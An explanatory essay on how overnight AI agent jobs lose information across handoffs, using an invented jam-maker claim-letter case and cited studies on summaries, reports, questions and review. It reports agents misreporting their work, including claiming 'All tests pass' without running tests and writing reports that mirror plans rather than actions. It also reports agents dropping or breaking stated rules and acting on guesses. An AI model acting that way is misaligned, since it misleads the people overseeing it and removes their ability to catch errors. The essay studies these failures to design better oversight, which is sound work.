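A job that an agent does overnight usually changes hands at least twice. One person briefs the agent in the evening, and the same person or another picks up the result in the morning. Researchers have studied parts of this process, mostly in programming and customer service, but no published study seems to follow one job from start to finish.

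### One rule overnight

In this invented example, Marta, an analyst at a jam maker, suspects that the company's glass jar supplier has been overcharging. At 18:00 she gives an AI agent the contract and a year of invoices, and asks it to work out the overcharge and draft a claim letter. Near the end of the chat she adds, "Send nothing to the supplier until legal confirms." She doesn't explain why. Under the contract, the first written claim fixes the amount, and legal is still checking which invoices to include.

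At about 02:00 the agent's software compacts the history into a summary. At 07:30 the agent posts a report. Marta is on a flight, so her colleague Tom opens it.

| Time | State of the work | The rule | The reason | Who has to ask legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00, after the briefing | In the request and the files | In one chat message | In Marta's head | Marta assumes that the agent will remind her |
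| 02:00, after the summary | In the files and the summary | "Legal is reviewing the letter" | In Marta's head | Nobody |
| 07:30, after the report | In the files and the report | Only in the saved chat | In Marta's head | Nobody |

The report ends, "Claim letter finished: 143 overcharged invoices, £18,400. Ready to send." Tom checks a few sums, finds them correct and tells the agent to send it. Marta's message is still in the saved chat, but the report gives him no reason to look there.

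Even a report that said "hold the letter for legal" might not have been enough. Tom would have held the letter, but he might have emailed the supplier to query a few invoices, and that email could have counted as the first claim.

### Six predictions

The earlier cases suggest what should go wrong in a job like this:

1. Rules that exist only in conversation disappear first, as they did when agents summarised their own work.
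2. Losses grow each time somebody rewrites an account from the previous one, as in Liu's relays.
3. The person who resumes the work acts before understanding it, as drivers take hold of the wheel before they know what is around them.
4. A narrow question gets a wrong answer, as the robotaxi's did in Austin.
5. People accept work that looks finished without checking it, as the night shift did with the airliner's tail.
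6. Nobody performs a duty that no named person has accepted, such as the approvals that Sun and colleagues had agents leave for someone else.

The first two come partly from experiments on AI agents, so more results from agents alone would be a weak test of them. Handoffs with a person on at least one side provide more useful evidence.

### Rules given only in conversation

Salle and colleagues' check of real coding sessions is the closest test of the first prediction, because the instructions came from people doing their own work. The summaries were much more likely to lose instructions about what to leave alone than instructions about what to build, which supports the prediction for the handoff from Marta to the agent's summary.

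There is less evidence about the handoff from the agent back to Tom. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents did, in a collection of 5,851 real sessions. About 63% of the statements in the reports described actions, 32% described outcomes, and 5% described something the agent had not done. A rule that survived the handoff would often appear in that last group ("I haven't sent the letter because legal hasn't confirmed"). Developers could therefore learn very little from these reports about what the agents had held back from doing, though the low share doesn't prove that rules got lost, since many sessions probably had none.

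Writing a rule down helps only if the agent reads it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which summarises several experiments on instruction files, reports that agents without a reminder opened a project's policy file in 12 of 347 runs. The count excludes the main instruction file, which the software loads automatically.

Agents can also keep following written rules that no longer apply. In another experiment, Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of choices. If Marta had put her rule in a file and legal had then confirmed by phone, the agent might have kept refusing to send the letter.

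No study seems to have tested whether a person who takes over later knows about a rule that the first person gave an agent in conversation.

### Losses over repeated rewriting

The best evidence for the second prediction comes from document editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulates long editing jobs in 52 fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The errors were few and severe, so a reader who spot-checked one version could easily have found nothing wrong. Larger documents and longer jobs made the damage worse, and giving the models tools didn't help.

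The simulation had no person correcting the document between edits, so it is unclear whether a reader like Tom would slow the damage. Newer models may also do better.

Even a single report leaves out most of the detail. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims about them. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is harmless, because nobody needs a list of every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled the plans instead of what they had done. A developer who remembers the plan would find such a report familiar and be reassured by it.

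### Resuming before understanding

People often step into an agent's work partway through. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that, among successful tasks its researchers gave to coding agents that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interventions at the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled. Neither company reported how well people understood the work when they stepped in.

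Customer service provides a larger test. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. About half supervised an AI agent that answered standard queries, and took over when it ran into trouble. Workers took over 65% of the agent's 11,069 chats. The researchers matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start:

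| Why the chat changed hands | Chats | Duration | Customers returning with the same issue | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 4,879 | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 954 | 41% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
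| It didn't | 3,874 | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The first row counts against the prediction. These workers took longer but did about as well as people who had handled the whole chat, so they probably got what they needed from the history and the customer. With frustrated customers, whose chats also reached them later, workers replied more slowly and wrote less, which looks more like giving up than acting too soon.

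The researchers randomly assigned workers to the AI system but did not randomize the reasons for handoffs. Frustrated customers may have had harder problems, and matching can't fully correct for that. The AI system is also more than two years old.

A more direct test could copy the driving experiments. Researchers could interrupt people like Tom two, five or ten minutes after they open an agent's work, and ask what is unfinished, what is forbidden and why. No one seems to have done this.

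### Questions that agents ask or fail to ask

AI agents often guess instead of asking the person a question. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, from exact to very vague, and switched off approval prompts.

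Agents stopped to ask a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination. When the instruction named the exact target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time. With the vaguest targets, that fell to 9%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a shared system (64% of runs) as when it would stay contained (66%).

The software an agent runs in affects how often it asks questions. One OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software and 11% in another program. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering a tool for it. The five combinations of model and software used fairly small or older models, so stronger models may guess less.

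Missing constraints are a particular problem. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that getting the information they asked for would raise agents' completion by 15 percentage points when the instruction was unclear about the goal, but their compliance by only 4.5 points when it was unclear about a constraint. A likely reason is that an agent with an incomplete goal gets stuck and has something to ask about, while an agent that has lost a constraint such as "send nothing to the supplier" can carry on.

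Agents can also ask poor questions. In *LHAW* (2026), a model judged the questions that agents asked a simulated user. It found questions that asked for too little in 26% of trials with questions, and in 48% of those where the task then failed. Hard tasks could cause both the poor questions and the failures, so this is only suggestive evidence that poor questions lead to failure.

When Claude Code stops on its own, it most often does so to offer the user a choice between approaches it has proposed (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops are to clarify a vague request and 11% are to get approval. These figures come from Anthropic, which used Claude to classify the stops. As with the robotaxi's question, the user can choose an option without noticing what the question leaves out. If the agent had asked Marta at 20:00 whether the letter should go "by email or by post", she might have typed "email",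 thinking of next week, and the agent might have read that as permission to send it immediately. Researchers haven't yet measured whether people answer narrow questions wrongly more often than fuller ones.

### Work that looks finished

The fifth prediction has the best support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a planted defect. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

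Participants missed 43 of 71 defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Experienced programmers caught more defects, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

A visible failure made people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the pattern suggests that a run of good results makes people less likely to catch the next hidden defect.

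On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contributors propose changes through pull requests, which a project's maintainers accept or reject. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of agent-written pull requests and 91.0% of human-written ones, and merged most of both without revision. Maintainers seem a little stricter with agents. Reviewers also go through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code, according to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

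AI agents, rather than people, sometimes review the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at pull requests with a recorded review. Of those written by agents, 58% had comments only from other agents and 8% had comments only from people. For those written by people, the figures were 53% and 25%. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

Closer checking would not have helped Tom, because the letter was correct and the rule was not in the invoices.

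### Who accepts responsibility

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues, who classified rejected agent-written pull requests by hand. Most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or their builds or tests failed. Abandonment fits the sixth prediction, since the agent has finished and no particular person has agreed to decide on the request. But people also abandon one another's contributions, so this finding doesn't show that agents make the problem worse.

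On Taobao, one named worker stayed responsible for each AI chat. This may have helped produce the good results for technical problems, but the experiment had no AI chats without a named worker for comparison. Workers still put weak effort into chats with frustrated customers. The pay scheme may have contributed to this, because workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone but a flat rate for each chat of the kind the AI could take.

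The closest experiment on naming an owner is still Srinivasan and colleagues' work with teams of AI agents, where a safety lead helped most reliably when combined with written requirements. Some open-source projects allow AI assistance but require human contributors to disclose it, keep a person involved and take responsibility for the result, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). Projects with such policies have more disclosure and longer review discussions, though this may be because more careful projects are more likely to adopt them.

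### Where the comparison with people fails

Marta's agent has an advantage over a worker going off shift because its software can easily save the whole chat and every action, including the exact wording of her rule. On Piper Alpha, there was no such record of a remark between two operators. Another agent can make good use of a complete record, as KC and Budathoki found with half-finished code.

Tom can also question the agent in the morning, whereas the lead operator at Texas City had gone home before the day shift arrived. If the agent can search the original chat, "Did Marta set any conditions?" is a good question. If it has only the summary, it may well answer "no" even if she did. An agent's account of its own work can be wrong too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-checked 99 claims that simple matching could not settle and found support in the logs for only 36. In one case the agent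 had reported "All tests pass" without running any tests. These were the harder claims, so the overall error rate is probably lower.

Agents don't tire as people do after weeks of 12-hour shifts. But *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by McMillan, with 1,650 Claude Code sessions, in which the odds of an agent following its instructions fell as it wrote more functions in a session. McMillan treated this result as exploratory.

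The largest disadvantage is the volume of work to check. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If checking took a tenth of the time the agents had spent, it would take about two and a half hours of each person's day. A better display helps only partly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found agents' errors faster with a redesigned display, but when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Giving Tom the complete log would therefore be a poor substitute for one line about legal.

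### Remedies in working systems

The most common remedy is an instruction file that the agent's software loads at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents and found that they generally followed these files, but used more steps and money without a significant gain in tasks solved. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable change in correctness over 288 runs with two agents. Neither result is a good reason to leave Marta's rule out of the file, because tests of finished code don't measure whether an agent waited.

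For rules, compliance is the better measure. A tool called ContextCov turns written rules into checks that run outside the model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that agents complied 88.3% of the time with these checks in place and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Anthropic's documentation similarly describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a weaker model read a rule, showed that it understood it and broke it anyway. The developers now use hooks to block the forbidden edits.

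In the jam maker's case, a hook could have blocked any email to the supplier until legal had put a confirmation in a folder that only legal can edit. This would have stopped both the agent and Tom, as long as Tom used the agent's email tool. But Marta would have had to set up the hook at 18:00 for a single letter, when typing one sentence felt like enough. An agent that offered to turn such a sentence into a hook would save most of that work.

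Approval prompts are easier to set up but weaker. Claude Code users approve 93% of them, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite. Most requests may deserve approval, but people who nearly always click "yes" have little reason to read closely. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to be changing how they supervise instead of giving up on it.

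Anthropic has since introduced an automatic mode in which software makes many of these decisions. Willison thinks it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. In the example, the request needed to go to legal, but any prompt would have gone to Tom, who had no reason to refuse.

Customer-service products focus on what the receiving person sees. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three of them. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. All three descriptions cover passing on the context, but not checking whether the receiver understands it.

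Readback would be easy to add here. Before sending the letter, the agent's email tool could prompt Tom to enter who had to confirm it, and he would discover that he didn't know. This check would work only if the software had kept Marta's rule to compare with his answer, and people might learn to click past it as they do with other prompts.
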